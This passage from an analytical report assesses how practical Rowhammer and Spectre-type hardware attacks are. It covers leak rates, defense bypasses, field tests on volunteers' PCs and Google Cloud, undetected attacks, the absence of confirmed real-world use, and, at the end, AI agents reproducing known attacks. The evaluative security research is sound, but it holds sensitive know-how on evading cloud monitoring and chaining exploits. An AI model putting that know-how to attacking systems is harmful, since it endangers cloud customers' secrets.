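| Attack | Processor | Reported rate | Time for one megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retbleed, 2022 | Intel Coffee Lake | 219 bytes/s | 76 minutes |
| Retbleed, 2022 | AMD Zen 2 | 3.9 KB/s | 4 minutes |
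| Google's Retbleed exploit, 2025 | AMD Zen 2 | 13 KB/s | 77 seconds |
| Training Solo, 2025, first exploit | Recent Intel | 1.7 KB/s | 10 minutes |
| Training Solo, 2025, second exploit | Older Intel | 17 KB/s | 59 seconds |
| VMScape, 2025 | AMD Zen 4 | 32 bytes/s | 9 hours |
| Interrupt Injection, 2026 | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes/s | 51 hours |
| Branch Target Reuse, 2026 | Modern Intel | 8 bytes/s | 35 hours |

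Interrupt Injection and Google's Retbleed exploit ran on the same generation of processor, but Interrupt Injection leaked 5.47 bytes per second and the Retbleed exploit leaked 13 kilobytes per second. At those rates, leaking a megabyte takes about 51 hours with Interrupt Injection and about 77 seconds with the Retbleed exploit. Interrupt Injection is therefore close to useless for copying a customer database, while the Retbleed exploit is slow but usable.

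But the most valuable secrets are small. A common type of encryption key is 32 bytes long, which takes about six seconds to read at 5.47 bytes per second. Searching for it by reading all 16 gigabytes of an ordinary computer's memory would take more than 90 years at that rate, and two weeks even at 13 kilobytes per second. A slow exploit is practical only if the attacker can work out where to look. In three to five minutes at 8 bytes per second, Branch Target Reuse can have read no more than about 2,400 bytes, so its success depended almost entirely on following the kernel's own records to the right place.

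Preparing an attack can also take longer than stealing the data. Before Trujillo and Yan could read anything useful, they had to defeat a protection that places the kernel at a random location in memory. They succeeded in all ten attempts, each of which took about nine minutes. The published rate of 5.47 bytes per second excludes that time.

Accuracy matters too. If 91.97 percent of bytes are correct and errors are independent, a single reading of a 32-byte key has about a 7 percent chance of being entirely correct (0.9197 to the power of 32). The attacker would have to read the key several times and compare the results. In a megabyte of text, the same error rate would leave about 80,000 wrong characters, but a reader could often still understand it.

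A leaked secret's usefulness also depends on its type. An attacker may be able to use a disk encryption key at once, but still has to crack a password hash by guessing, and a long random password will probably withstand that. The attacker's starting position can matter more than any of these numbers. VMScape is about 400 times slower than Google's Retbleed exploit, but it works from a rented virtual machine on much newer processors, so it might be the better choice for attacking a cloud provider.

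### How fixes move the target

Trujillo and Yan trace the sequence of defenses against Spectre v2 and the attacks that defeated them. The table gives approximate dates for five of these defenses.

| Defense | Introduced | Published bypass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retpoline | 2018 | Retbleed, 2022 | About 4 years |
| Isolated predictions (Intel's eIBRS) | Late 2018 | Branch History Injection, 2022 | About 3 years |
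| AMD's jmp2ret | 2022 | Inception, 2023 | About 1 year |
| AMD's saferet | 2023 | Interrupt Injection, 2026 | About 3 years |
| Clearing or isolating branch history on Intel | 2024 | Training Solo, 2025 | About 1 year |

As with Rowhammer, the gaps show no steady trend. The attacks also come from a small research community. Razavi, who worked on several of the Rowhammer attacks, co-authored both *RETBLEED* and *Branch Privilege Injection*, and VUSec has worked on both Rowhammer and transient execution.

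An attacker has to start again with each row in the table. An Inception exploit that a criminal group finished in late 2023 would have failed on any AMD machine with the new saferet defense. The group could still have used it on machines without recent updates, but only after finding some with the right processor and kernel and getting its own code running on them. Such machines are likely to have ordinary software flaws as well.

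Agreed delays before publication make this problem worse for the attacker. Trujillo and Yan told AMD and Intel about Interrupt Injection on February 5, 2026. The Linux fix is dated June 2, and the attack became public on August 6. Anyone who started from the published paper was about two months behind the fix. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reported that the researchers' code was also public by late August. The code reduces the skill needed for an attack, but only against machines without the update.

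Updates do not reach every machine, though, and administrators cannot always tell which machines have them. The Hacker News found that AMD's bulletin named neither the Linux patch nor a version that contained it, and that the flaw had no entry in the standard vulnerability database. An administrator would have had to know the patch's title to check for it.

Fixes can also be faulty. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, built an attack by one program on another after finding that an Intel instruction for erasing predictions left some of them in place. Wikner blamed buggy microcode and called this an emerging problem in modern processors. Cleaning the predictor again after each interrupt, an obvious remedy for Interrupt Injection, might make that attack more reliable on Intel, because it depends on the predictor being in the same state every time.

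Old attacks can also become useful again. Interrupt Injection works on AMD processors by reviving Inception, which the saferet mitigation had stopped three years earlier, so a group that had kept its Inception exploit would have had less work to do.

This makes speed more important for processor flaws than for Rowhammer, where a vulnerable memory module may stay vulnerable for a decade. If adapting an attack takes a year and most targets install the fix within six months, the work is mostly wasted. If an AI agent could cut the year to a few weeks, the attacker would reach some of those targets before they installed the fix. The added speed would help little in a case like Interrupt Injection, where the fix came before the paper.

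### Conditions in the laboratory

The result of a test can depend on which processors the researchers chose. Interrupt Injection produced a complete exploit on one of four machines. MIT News reports that one of Intel's hardware protections held on one generation of processor and failed on another, so a test on one chip does not reliably predict the result on other chips, even those with the same nominal defense.

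They also knew the exact software they were attacking. These exploits often depend on where particular pieces of code are in the kernel, which can change between versions. The Interrupt Injection exploit ran on one specific build of Linux 6.14, and OpenNET lists another build of 6.14 for Branch Target Reuse. A default installation of a popular system is a fair target, since many real machines run one. But an attacker on an unfamiliar machine would have to identify the version and perhaps adapt the exploit, and the papers seldom measure how long that takes.

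Other activity on the machine is probably the largest unknown. The GraalVM result shows how ordinary activity can defeat an attack completely. Trujillo and Yan restarted their computer after every attempt and used all eight processor cores and, when searching for the password file, more than 10 of its 16 gigabytes of memory. A busy server might not have that much to spare, and its owner might notice. They measured the leak rate on 4,096 random bytes they had planted. This is a sound way to check accuracy, but it leaves out the search for a real secret.

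The samples are also small. Five successes in ten attempts give a 95 percent confidence interval of 19 to 81 percent for the success rate on that one machine, and no estimate for any other. VUSec's L1TF Reloaded, which combined two older flaws, is one of the few attacks demonstrated outside these laboratory conditions, on commercial clouds.

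## Tests on strangers' machines and commercial clouds

Two studies have tested hardware attacks on machines that the researchers had not prepared. In FLIPPYRAM, volunteers ran an automated Rowhammer test on their own computers. In Rain, VUSec rented virtual machines from Google and Amazon and tried to read data from a neighboring virtual machine. These studies are the most direct public evidence on the third stage, although FLIPPYRAM tested only for bit flips and Rain covered only one type of server at each company.

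### Rowhammer on 822 computers

Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues note in *FLIPPYRAM* that recent Rowhammer studies have each tested fewer than 50 memory modules, and most fewer than five. In *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2025), three members of that team had urged the field to test more modules and to distinguish attacks that work in real-world conditions from theoretical ones.

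For FLIPPYRAM, the team bought about 3,000 USB sticks, loaded the test onto them and gave them out at a security conference, a Linux conference and several universities. Participants started their computers from the stick, accepted the risks and left the test running, for eight hours by default. The stick carried its own operating system and did not touch the computer's disk. Between December 30, 2024 and June 30, 2025, participants uploaded 1,006 datasets from 822 computers, because some people tested the same machine more than once.

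The test had two main steps, mapping the memory and then running Rowhammer tools on it. To a program, memory is one long list of addresses, but the processor spreads those addresses over chips and rows according to an undocumented formula that differs between systems. Most Rowhammer attacks need the formula to find addresses in neighboring rows. In a laboratory, researchers can work it out for their own machine and adjust the attack by hand. FLIPPYRAM had to do this without help, using five published mapping tools. It then ran up to seven published Rowhammer tools, two of which need no map.

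Mapping succeeded in 453 datasets (45 percent), and 126 datasets (12.5 percent of the total) showed bit flips. Some computers were tested more than once, so counting each computer once gives a better estimate of the share of machines with flips. By that count, 93 of the 822 computers (11.3 percent) had them.

Heckel and colleagues report that 27.8 percent of the successfully mapped datasets (126 of 453) showed flips. That is somewhat too high, because their own breakdown by processor implies that mapping had failed in about 29 of the 126 cases, and one of the two tools that need no map found flips anyway. Excluding those cases leaves about 97 of 453, or 21 percent. Each step therefore failed in more than half of the cases where it was tried.

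The results varied greatly with the type of machine.

| Memory | Processor | Datasets | With bit flips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | Intel | 286 | 80 | 28% |
| DDR3 | AMD | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| DDR4 | Intel | 365 | 43 | 12% |
| DDR4 | AMD | 137 | 1 | 0.7% |
| DDR5 | All | 83 | 0 | 0% |

### Weak tools or resistant memory

Heckel and colleagues attribute the low success rate more to the tools than to the memory, and much of their evidence supports this. Of the 880 datasets without flips, 524 had failed at the mapping step. Researchers had written the mapping tools as proofs of concept and checked them on only one or a few systems. On unfamiliar machines, the tools often crashed or ran out of time, and even the most dependable one finished in fewer than half of the datasets. The Blacksmith attack, which had flipped bits in all 40 modules in earlier laboratory tests, finished in 299 datasets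 in this study and flipped bits in 40.

The near-absence of flips on AMD machines also reflects the limits of the tools more than the strength of the memory. ZenHammer had worked on AMD processors in the laboratory, but the team could not add it to the study in time. Slides for the conference talk *FLIPPYRAM* (Heckel, Sayadi and colleagues, 2026) also attribute the lack of DDR5 flips to a lack of tools. The Phoenix attack on DDR5 became public only after the study had ended. In the talk summary *Rowhammer in the Wild* (Heckel, Adamsky and Gruss, 2025), members of the team mention two other new attacks, one that runs in JavaScript on current DDR4 systems and one that gets past error correction on DDR4. Repeating the study with the newer tools would probably reveal more vulnerable machines.

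Flips also appeared more often in longer tests, rising from 4.7 percent of three-hour runs to 10.6 percent of eight-hour runs and 30.7 percent of 60-hour runs. But the 60-hour runs took place in the computer rooms of the researchers' own institution, on DDR4 machines with memory of a single speed, so the last figure may reflect those machines as much as the extra time. The same rooms account for 54 of the 59 vulnerable modules at that speed, so a good part of the DDR4 result comes from similar computers that did not belong to strangers.

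The cause is much less clear in the 356 datasets where mapping worked but no flips appeared. Only 2.4 percent of Micron's modules showed flips, compared with about 30 percent of Samsung's and SK Hynix's. Heckel and colleagues suggest that Micron's defenses may be better, or that the published attacks happen to work better on the other two manufacturers' modules, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

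The researchers estimate that 10 to 20 percent of machines are open to automated Rowhammer, and they think better techniques could raise that to 20 to 40 percent. The higher range is an informed guess, since they tested no improved tools. An increase seems reasonable for machines where memory mapping failed and for AMD machines, because in those cases a specific tool failed or was missing. It is less certain for memory that was mapped successfully but still resisted attack.

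### From a bit flip to a victim

Heckel and colleagues call 12.5 percent a lower bound and, in the paper's abstract, "enough to be a practical vector for threat actors". It is probably a lower bound on the share of these machines in which someone could flip bits in memory, but it is closer to an upper bound on the share that an intruder using the same tools could take over.

One reason is that the test had privileges that an intruder would lack. The USB system let the tools reserve memory in unbroken one-gigabyte blocks and look up physical addresses. An ordinary program on a victim's computer usually cannot do either without administrator rights, which most Rowhammer attacks are meant to obtain. All the tools that worked well against DDR4 needed the large blocks. Some published attacks do not need them, but FLIPPYRAM did not measure how often those attacks work on unfamiliar machines.

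The test also counted any flip, wherever it landed. One tool found 34 flips across 33 datasets, while another found more than 586,000 across 49. A machine with thousands of flips gives an attacker many chances to change something important, but a single flip after hours of trying is probably useless. The slowest machine took 617 minutes to show its first flip, and an intruder would not know beforehand whether the wait would be worthwhile.

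The researchers attempted no exploits, and they acknowledge that using their framework for real attacks would take "serious engineering effort". That acknowledgment fits the evidence better than the abstract, which describes the attacks as "weaponizable". FLIPPYRAM measured an effect that belongs to the first of the four stages, though it did so on the kind of machines used in the third.

The volunteers may also have had unusual computers. Most were security researchers, students or enthusiasts, and some students received extra course credit. Heckel and colleagues reply that these people buy processors and memory from the same companies as everyone else, and that laboratory samples are probably more biased. Both points are fair, but the result also depends on the mix of old and new machines. About 30 percent of the datasets came from computers with DDR3, in which flips were three times as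 common as in DDR4. Without them, the overall figure would be 6 percent instead of 12.5.

### Stealing a key on Google Cloud

Transient-execution attacks should matter most in the cloud, where anyone can pay to run code on a company's machines, according to *Spectre in the real world* (2025). This is the description of the talk in which the team announced its attack at WHY2025, a Dutch hacker conference.

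The attack, L1TF Reloaded, combines two weaknesses known since 2018. One is L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), which affects older Intel processors and lets a virtual machine read whatever is in the fastest cache of the processor core it is using, including other people's data. The complete software fix would slow servers too much, so cloud companies clear that cache before a customer's virtual machine runs and keep different customers off the same core. The host's own software can still run on the core alongside a customer's virtual machine, and Linux developers had doubted that anyone could exploit this in practice.

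The second weakness, half-Spectre, is a fragment of code that can load secret data after a wrong prediction but cannot reveal it. Such fragments are common, and programmers regarded them as harmless. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues used one in the host's software to load a secret into the cache, then read it with L1TF.

Google and Amazon gave permission, and the team told them in advance which machines it would attack and when. The researchers rented whole servers so that no other customer's data was at risk, and they attacked only virtual machines they had set up themselves. Both companies confirmed that these servers had the same hardware and software as shared ones. Otherwise the researchers had no more access or information than an ordinary customer, and they did not know which version of the host software was running or which defenses were active.

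The team targeted a web server's private key, which a thief could use to impersonate the website. On Google Cloud, the team ran the attack 28 times across six mostly idle servers. It obtained the complete key in 25 runs, in 14.2 hours on average. The time varied because the first step, a search for a starting point in the host's memory, could take anywhere from half an hour to three days. This step took three-quarters of the average run and caused all three failures. Reading the key took less than half an hour.

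The researchers then added three virtual machines that kept the server's cache, disk and network busy, and requested pages from the victim's website 100 times a second. The attack succeeded in all ten runs, taking 15.2 hours on average, compared with 14.2 hours on idle servers. (SecurityWeek's *Researchers Earn $150,000 for L1TF Exploit Leaking Data From Public Cloud* mistakenly gives 14.2 hours as the average for noisy conditions.) With so few runs and such variable times, the one-hour difference doesn't show that the added load slowed the attack. If the runs were independent, ten successes in ten imply a success rate of at least 74 percent under those conditions, with 95 percent confidence.

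This study meets the third stage's requirements better than anything else in the public record. Google had chosen the chips, settings and defenses, and the paper reports the failures. But the researchers supplied the victims and the noise. They also put the attacker and victim on the same server, although a real customer cannot choose who shares their server. An attacker could rent machines, see who else was on them and steal from whoever looked valuable. Targeting a particular company would be harder, but the study does not measure by how much.

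The 15-hour average also leaves out preparation. Hertogh and colleagues first developed the exploit on their own server, then worked out, partly by hand, how Google's and Amazon's host software differed from the public version of Linux. They describe tests and development over several months but do not report how many hours of expert work were involved.

### Why the attack failed on Amazon

The same method read the host's memory more accurately on Amazon's cloud than on Google's, which had an additional, undisclosed defense. At the speed the team used, about one byte per second, about 95 percent of bytes were correct on Amazon and only half on Google. The team could still steal data on Google's cloud by checking its readings and repeating them. On Amazon's cloud, the researchers could tell that other virtual machines were present but could not read their contents. Amazon's host software keeps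 customers' memory out of its own address space, so the processor has no address for that memory and cannot be tricked into loading it.

Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, therefore told the companies that customer data was "at direct risk" on Google's cloud but not on Amazon's. Saidi, in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, likewise wrote that customers' data on Amazon's current system was not at risk. Hertogh's group cautioned, however, that it had not checked whether some customer data remained readable elsewhere in the host, and that the host's own data could help an attacker exploit a different flaw.

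Google paid them $151,515, the highest reward its cloud program had ever given. Amazon sponsored part of the research, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data* (2025). The team reported the attack in May 2025 and announced it on August 11. Google said the same day, in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, that it had already fixed its servers and that customers didn't need to do anything.

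The team wrote a Linux patch that removes the code fragment it had used, and both companies installed it. The patch stops the published exploit but may leave similar fragments in place. In 2020, Google had tried to find and remove every such fragment in this part of Linux, but it missed this one. A more thorough fix is address space isolation, which hides sensitive memory from the host's software except when the software needs it. Google introduced this isolation on its vulnerable processors in response to the attack.

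Other cloud companies could not simply copy Google. *mm* (2025), a set of changes proposed for Linux that September, says Google's production version is "totally different" from the proposed one and would probably have performance problems if Google extended it. In December, Jackman (2025), a Google engineer, still presented the latest work as an early prototype. Linux developers had asked for a version that would also protect against ordinary programs, and the first attempt was very slow.

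The number of exposed servers is unclear because the companies do not publish what is in their data centers. Using public specifications, Hertogh and colleagues found that 4 of Amazon's 10 general-purpose machine types with Intel processors and 4 of Google's 20 Intel types might run on vulnerable chips.

### Nobody noticed

Both companies told the researchers that their monitoring had flagged none of the attacks, which the team ran on their systems over several months. The companies knew about the tests, so they could check their records for these attacks. Google had been monitoring for some kinds of L1TF attack since 2018. Hertogh and colleagues know of no reliable way for a host to detect the attack, which causes none of the faults that ordinary monitoring looks for.

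If monitoring misses attacks that certainly took place, a lack of detections is very weak evidence that there have been no others. On August 12, 2025, a day after the Rain announcement, Google Cloud published a notice about two other Intel flaws, one of which could let a program load memory it should not have access to. Google gave a common reassurance, that it had found no evidence of exploitation and received no reports of any. This is much less reassuring for a flaw that leaks data through the processor than it would be for a software flaw, because break-ins through software often leave crashes, log entries or strange files.

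An attacker could still be noticed when using the stolen data. For example, a website's owner might find out that someone had used a stolen key to impersonate the site. But the owner would probably suspect a careless employee or a software bug, and by then the server might hold no evidence of the attack. Rowhammer attacks are probably easier to notice, because failed attempts can crash programs or cause memory errors that the machine records.

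None of this is evidence that criminals or spies have used such attacks. It does mean that the lack of known cases is weaker evidence against leaks in the cloud than against most other kinds of attack.

### Different obstacles

The main obstacle in FLIPPYRAM was that the tools had to work on hundreds of combinations of processor and memory, and when one failed, no expert was there to find out why. Cloud servers are much more uniform. Once Hertogh and colleagues had worked out how Google's host software was arranged, the exploit ran on six servers, and the paper reports no further changes to it.

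Noise made no measurable difference, though skeptics had expected it to defeat attacks in the cloud. Not knowing the details of the host was a real obstacle, but overcoming it mostly took expert work that had to be done only once. The researchers could reduce that work by practicing on the public software from which both companies had built their systems.

An attack developed on one cloud server may work on thousands like it, while one developed on a home computer may be of little use on the next. But uniformity also helps the defender. Google repaired its servers before the public had heard of the attack, while nobody can do the same for the 93 computers whose memory had bit flips in FLIPPYRAM.

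## What attackers have been seen to use

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using Rowhammer or a transient-execution flaw to attack someone without their consent. There was only weak evidence behind two episodes, in 2018 and 2021, that at first looked like the start of real attacks. Attackers have used at least one other kind of hardware weakness, in iPhones, and that case helps explain why they seem not to have used these two.

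### Official ratings

The clearest official statement comes from the US agency CISA, which rates the exploitation status of Spectre's first variant as "none", according to a GCVE record updated on May 28, 2026. The variant is therefore presumably absent from CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, which had 1,414 entries by September 2025. CISA was not very careful with this rating, though, because its scheme has a middle value for flaws with public exploit code, and CVELogic's *CVE-2017-5753* lists such code from January 3, 2018, the day Spectre became public.

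CVELogic also lists an EPSS score that seems to contradict CISA. EPSS is a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, and in June 2026 it gave the same variant a score of 93.84 percent. The model bases its estimates on features such as public exploit code and online discussion, and Spectre has a great deal of both. Nobody has published an incident that confirms the prediction.

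Databases give particular Rowhammer attacks their own entries, so no single rating covers Rowhammer as a whole. For Phoenix, the 2025 attack on DDR5 memory, a summary on OffSeq's threat feed lists no known exploits in the wild, which is much weaker evidence than an investigation would provide. The claim that nobody has used Rowhammer rests mostly on the absence of any report in the 12 years since its disclosure. Attackers had published research to draw on, as Mutlu and Kim counted tens of further works demonstrating Rowhammer attacks by 2019.

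### The samples of early 2018

Within a month of the Spectre and Meltdown disclosures, AV-TEST, which tests antivirus products, had collected 139 files related to the two flaws, and some reports described them as malware. According to eWEEK, McAfee believed there were more than 400, while a manager at Avast thought 139 was very few, since Avast saw tens of thousands of new malicious files a day.

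In *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre*, Grooten (2018) looked up some of the files on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus engines. They had names like "MeltdownTest.exe", which a criminal would be unlikely to choose. They also lacked the obfuscation that malware authors usually add to make code harder to detect and analyze. AV-TEST itself thought most of the files were proofs of concept.

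The security company Fortinet then analyzed every publicly available sample, about 83 percent of AV-TEST's collection. TechTarget reports that all of them were based on the researchers' published test code. Fortinet did not have access to the other 17 percent, about two dozen files, and suggested that nondisclosure agreements might cover some of them. There is no evidence about whether those files were also based on the test code.

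The files show that people picked up the published code quickly. AV-TEST found versions for Windows, Linux and macOS, and others in JavaScript for web browsers. Many probably came from researchers and administrators checking whether their own machines were vulnerable.

### The Canvas exploit

In February 2021 someone uploaded working Spectre exploits for Linux and Windows to VirusTotal. Researcher Julien Voisin's *Spectre exploits in the "wild"* (2021) analyzes the Linux version and reports that, on a vulnerable lab computer, the exploit copied the file of users' password hashes in a couple of minutes. The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* called this the first public, working Spectre exploit capable of real damage.

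The exploit was three years old. It came from Canvas, a toolkit that the company Immunity sold to security testers. Immunity's *CANVAS Early Updates*, a dated list of what subscribers received, has its first Spectre entry on January 26, 2018, 23 days after Spectre was disclosed. Immunity updated the exploit in February and March, then included it in the general release in May (*CANVAS 7.18 released*, 2018). A Windows version followed on August 2. Immunity also built a framework for writing exploits of this type, according to its *Recent kernel memory disclosure bugs in CANVAS* (2018).

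Twenty-three days was not unusually slow for Immunity. The same list includes an exploit for Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common logging program, about a week after the flaw became public in December 2021, and one for Zerologon, a flaw in Windows servers, about four months after its technical details were published. These intervals depend on what Immunity chose to work on first, but they suggest that an experienced team could write an exploit for Spectre about as fast as for many software flaws.

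Criminals could have had the exploit well before Voisin found it. The Record learned of a cracked copy of Canvas on an underground hacking forum. An analyst at the security company Recorded Future said cracked versions had been circulating in private Telegram channels since at least October 2020. The Record found no evidence that anyone had used the exploit against a victim, and noted that the person who uploaded the files might have been a professional tester.

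The cracked copy was of limited use by then. Moritz Lipp, one of the researchers who discovered Spectre, said in SecurityWeek's *Should You Be Concerned About the Recently Leaked Spectre Exploits?* that it needed an older Linux kernel and a processor with a protection called SMAP turned off. Voisin found that it supported only three Linux distributions and probably relied on kernel code that developers had fixed in 2018. Voisin also told SecurityWeek that there were "better ways to escalate privileges on Linux", such as a recent flaw in sudo, a standard administration program.

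The leak was close to a natural experiment on whether a shortage of skill explains the delay. It gave a finished Spectre exploit to people who could never have written one, and no known attacks followed. But criminals would still have needed skill to adapt the exploit to newer machines, so lack of skill could still have been an obstacle. The leak does suggest that an AI system that only reproduced an old exploit would change little.

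Meltdown is a better test of whether attackers lacked skill or incentive, because CERT/CC judged that the same code worked on most vulnerable machines. Attackers had public test code in January 2018, when many computers still lacked the patches, and needed little skill to adapt it. But the samples that analysts could examine from those weeks contained only variations on that test code. This suggests that attackers lacked incentive rather than skill, provided that somebody would have noticed real attacks.

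### Uninterested or undetected

Grooten predicted in February 2018 that malware using either flaw would remain rare. Reading memory doesn't let attackers run their own code or give them the stored files they usually want. Grooten pointed to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software that also exposed chunks of memory, and doubted that attackers had used it much, if at all.

In April 2014, Canada's tax agency announced that someone had used Heartbleed, a software flaw that leaks server memory, to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers. Heartbleed worked over the internet against any vulnerable server, whereas Spectre and Meltdown normally require the attacker to be running code on the target machine already. Attackers will use a memory leak if it is easy enough to exploit, but Spectre and Meltdown are harder. VUSec, whose own work shows that such attacks can succeed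 on commercial clouds, lists the reasons security specialists still doubt the threat: the attacks demand expert knowledge, leak data slowly and unreliably, and work only when attacker and victim share a processor.

Alternatively, attacks may have happened without anyone noticing. Before Voisin's post, none of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged the Canvas exploit, although Immunity had been selling it for three years. Soon afterwards, 27 of 63 did. Anyone who used it in those three years would probably have got past ordinary antivirus software.

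Specialized monitoring has also failed, both in VUSec's tests on Google's and Amazon's clouds and at Cloudflare. Cloudflare runs small programs for many customers inside a single process, which makes Spectre a particular concern, and it built a detector for such attacks. *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, by Schwarzl and Pedersen, describes how a team that included Cloudflare researchers got past that detector on the company's live service. Their attack leaked up to 12 bits per second of a secret they had planted, with more than 99 percent accuracy. At that speed, reading a 32-byte encryption key takes about 21 seconds, compared with more than two hours for the attack that researchers published in 2021.

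The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) reports that the researchers measured the attack at night, when the servers' processors were only 10 to 25 percent busy. Heavier loads slowed the attack but did not stop it.

Cloudflare has since added protections, and it says it found no signs of active exploitation over the last three years. However, the team did its research within that period, in 2024 and early 2025, and the detector missed the team's attack. Cloudflare's statement would be more reassuring if the company had rechecked its old records with a detector known to catch such attacks, but Schwarzl and Pedersen do not say whether it did.

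Rowhammer is easier to notice, at least on machines with error correction. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the GPUThor researchers advise graphics card owners to watch the error counts. An owner who did would see that something was wrong, but would probably suspect a failing card first.

How much we can infer from the absence of reported attacks depends on how likely an attack is to become public. Suppose attackers had run ten separate campaigns. If each had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, there would be a 35 percent chance that we had heard of none of them. If each had a 50 percent chance, that figure would be about one in a thousand. Widespread criminal use therefore seems unlikely, because an attack on thousands of victims gives investigators many chances to capture the tools. But a few careful operations by an intelligence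 service could easily have gone unnoticed.

A cloud company could get better evidence by running test attacks on its own servers, measuring what share its monitoring catches, and then searching its stored records. If the monitoring caught most of the tests and the search found no real attacks, undetected attacks would seem less likely. Researchers could also rent virtual machines and keep decoy keys only in memory. If somebody used one of those keys elsewhere, a leak from memory would be a leading explanation.

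Captured toolkits and leaked messages from criminal groups would be even more informative, because they don't depend on anyone noticing the attack. If a large collection of this material contained many ordinary exploits but no hardware ones, that would suggest attackers aren't interested in hardware exploits. But even one tailored Spectre exploit in a spy agency's toolkit would suggest that investigators had been missing attacks.

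### The hidden feature in Apple's chips

Operation Triangulation was a spying campaign against iPhones, including those of employees at Kaspersky, the security company that named it. Kaspersky researchers Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) describe how the attack began with an iMessage attachment that infected the phone without the owner doing anything. The attackers used four previously unknown vulnerabilities. One was an undocumented hardware feature in Apple's chips, which let them write to memory that a hardware protection was supposed to guard.

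Apple's own software did not use the feature. Larin and colleagues found no reference to it in the firmware or public source code. They guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory had used it for testing, or that it was in the chips by mistake. They could not work out how the attackers had learned about it. Apple fixed the vulnerability with a software update that blocks access to the feature.

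Nobody has publicly established who was behind the campaign. Kaspersky said it could not attribute the attack to any known group. BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature* reports that Russian officials blamed the US National Security Agency without offering evidence, and that thousands of people at embassies and diplomatic missions in Russia might have had their iPhones infected.

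Larin and colleagues call this "the most sophisticated attack chain we have ever seen", and one of its exploits alone had about 11,000 lines of code. Few criminals could recover the cost of building it, but an intelligence service might think it worthwhile for access to diplomats' phones.

The feature was also predictable, since the chip wrote the data where the attackers wanted it whenever they made a correctly formed request. The exploit worked on five generations of Apple chips, which covered a large share of the iPhones in use. With Rowhammer, an attacker may wait hours for a bit flip that lands in the wrong place or crashes the machine, and a phone that keeps crashing can make its user suspicious.

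Above all, the attackers had no easier way to get what they needed. On most computers, someone who has broken into the kernel controls the whole system. *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* (Schneier on Security, 2024) explains that newer iPhones have a further protection, which still prevents an intruder in the kernel from doing important things like injecting malicious code into other programs. The attackers used the hardware feature to get past that protection. On an ordinary PC, Rowhammer and Spectre exploits mostly let attackers control the kernel or read its memory, which they can often do through a software flaw instead.

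One case can't show which of these differences mattered most, but the lack of an easier route is the most convincing explanation. Spies also have valuable targets who use PCs, and they have had no documented need for hardware attacks on those machines. Secrecy probably helped too, because Apple could not defend against a weakness it didn't know attackers had found, whereas vendors have spent years building defenses against Rowhammer and Spectre.

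If this explanation is right, the first confirmed attack using either flaw will most likely target a system with strong software protections and valuable data. Commercial clouds fit that description, because the barrier between customers' virtual machines is hard to cross by other means. The evidence from Google and Cloudflare suggests that an attack there could stay hidden.

Triangulation also gives a rough idea of how long a careful group can avoid discovery. According to Malpedia, the group had been active since at least 2019, about four years before Kaspersky revealed the hardware feature in December 2023. The attackers may not have used the feature from the beginning. They erased traces of the exploit from infected phones, and were caught after attacking a company that investigates such attacks.

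### Compared with software flaws

Most software flaws also go unused. According to CISA's 2021 figures, attackers used less than 4 percent of flaws, and they began using only a quarter of those after the first 28 days. A flaw still unused after four weeks therefore has about a 1 percent chance of later use. The figures are five years old, and attackers may well be faster now.

A cruder count gives an even lower share. CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* listed 1,414 vulnerabilities, about half a percent of the roughly 300,000 published by September 2025. This understates the share that attackers have used, because CISA lists only vulnerabilities with reliable evidence of use and a clear remedy.

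Spectre was an unusual flaw, though. It was famous, had public code on the first day, and had a commercial exploit within a month. Log4Shell had similar publicity and public code, and attackers were using it on a large scale within days. Log4Shell let someone take over a distant server by sending it a line of text, while Spectre lets someone already running code on a machine read its memory slowly. This difference in what the exploits do explains the contrast in how much attackers used them better than any shortage of skill or tools.

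### From disclosure to use

Times in the table are measured from public disclosure. Success on machines the tester did not prepare is the hardest stage to put a date on, because tests of this stage measured different things. For Rowhammer, Heckel and colleagues measured only bit flips, and VUSec's takeover of an audience member's phone on Dutch television was a single success. For transient execution, researchers stole secrets from live commercial services, but they had planted those secrets themselves.

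| Stage | Rowhammer | Transient execution |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Mid-2014 | January 3, 2018 |
| Effect shown | At disclosure | At disclosure |
| Laboratory exploit with a real security consequence | About 9 months (Project Zero, March 2015) | Within a month (Immunity, January 2018) |
| Success on machines the tester did not prepare | About 11 years for bit flips (Heckel and colleagues, data to June 2025); no published success rate for a complete exploit | About 7 years (Cloudflare's service, 2024 to early 2025; Google Cloud, 2025) |
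| Use by real attackers | None publicly documented after 12 years | None publicly documented after almost 9 years |

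## Controlled experiments with AI on hardware security tasks

The lack of known real-world attacks may be due more to weak incentives than to scarce skill, but skill is what AI could most directly supply. Between February 2025 and November 2026, seven research teams measured how well AI systems do some hardware security tasks. They asked the systems to reproduce known attacks, find new leaks, map undocumented processors, or look for flaws in chip designs and firmware. None asked an AI to attempt Rowhammer.

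### Reproducing known attacks

In *uGen*, Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) asked language models to reproduce two published attacks, Spectre variant 1 and Prime+Probe. Prime+Probe is a cache attack from 2006 in which the attacker fills part of a shared cache, lets the victim run, and then times its own accesses to see whether the victim used that part. Working code for both attacks is public, but adapting it to another processor usually takes an expert.

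In the uGen system, one AI agent writes the program, and another runs it on the target machine and judges the result. The agents have ordinary programming tools, specialized tools for measuring the processor, and a set of short documents about the attack. AI agents wrote these documents beforehand by comparing a model's failed attempts with working code.

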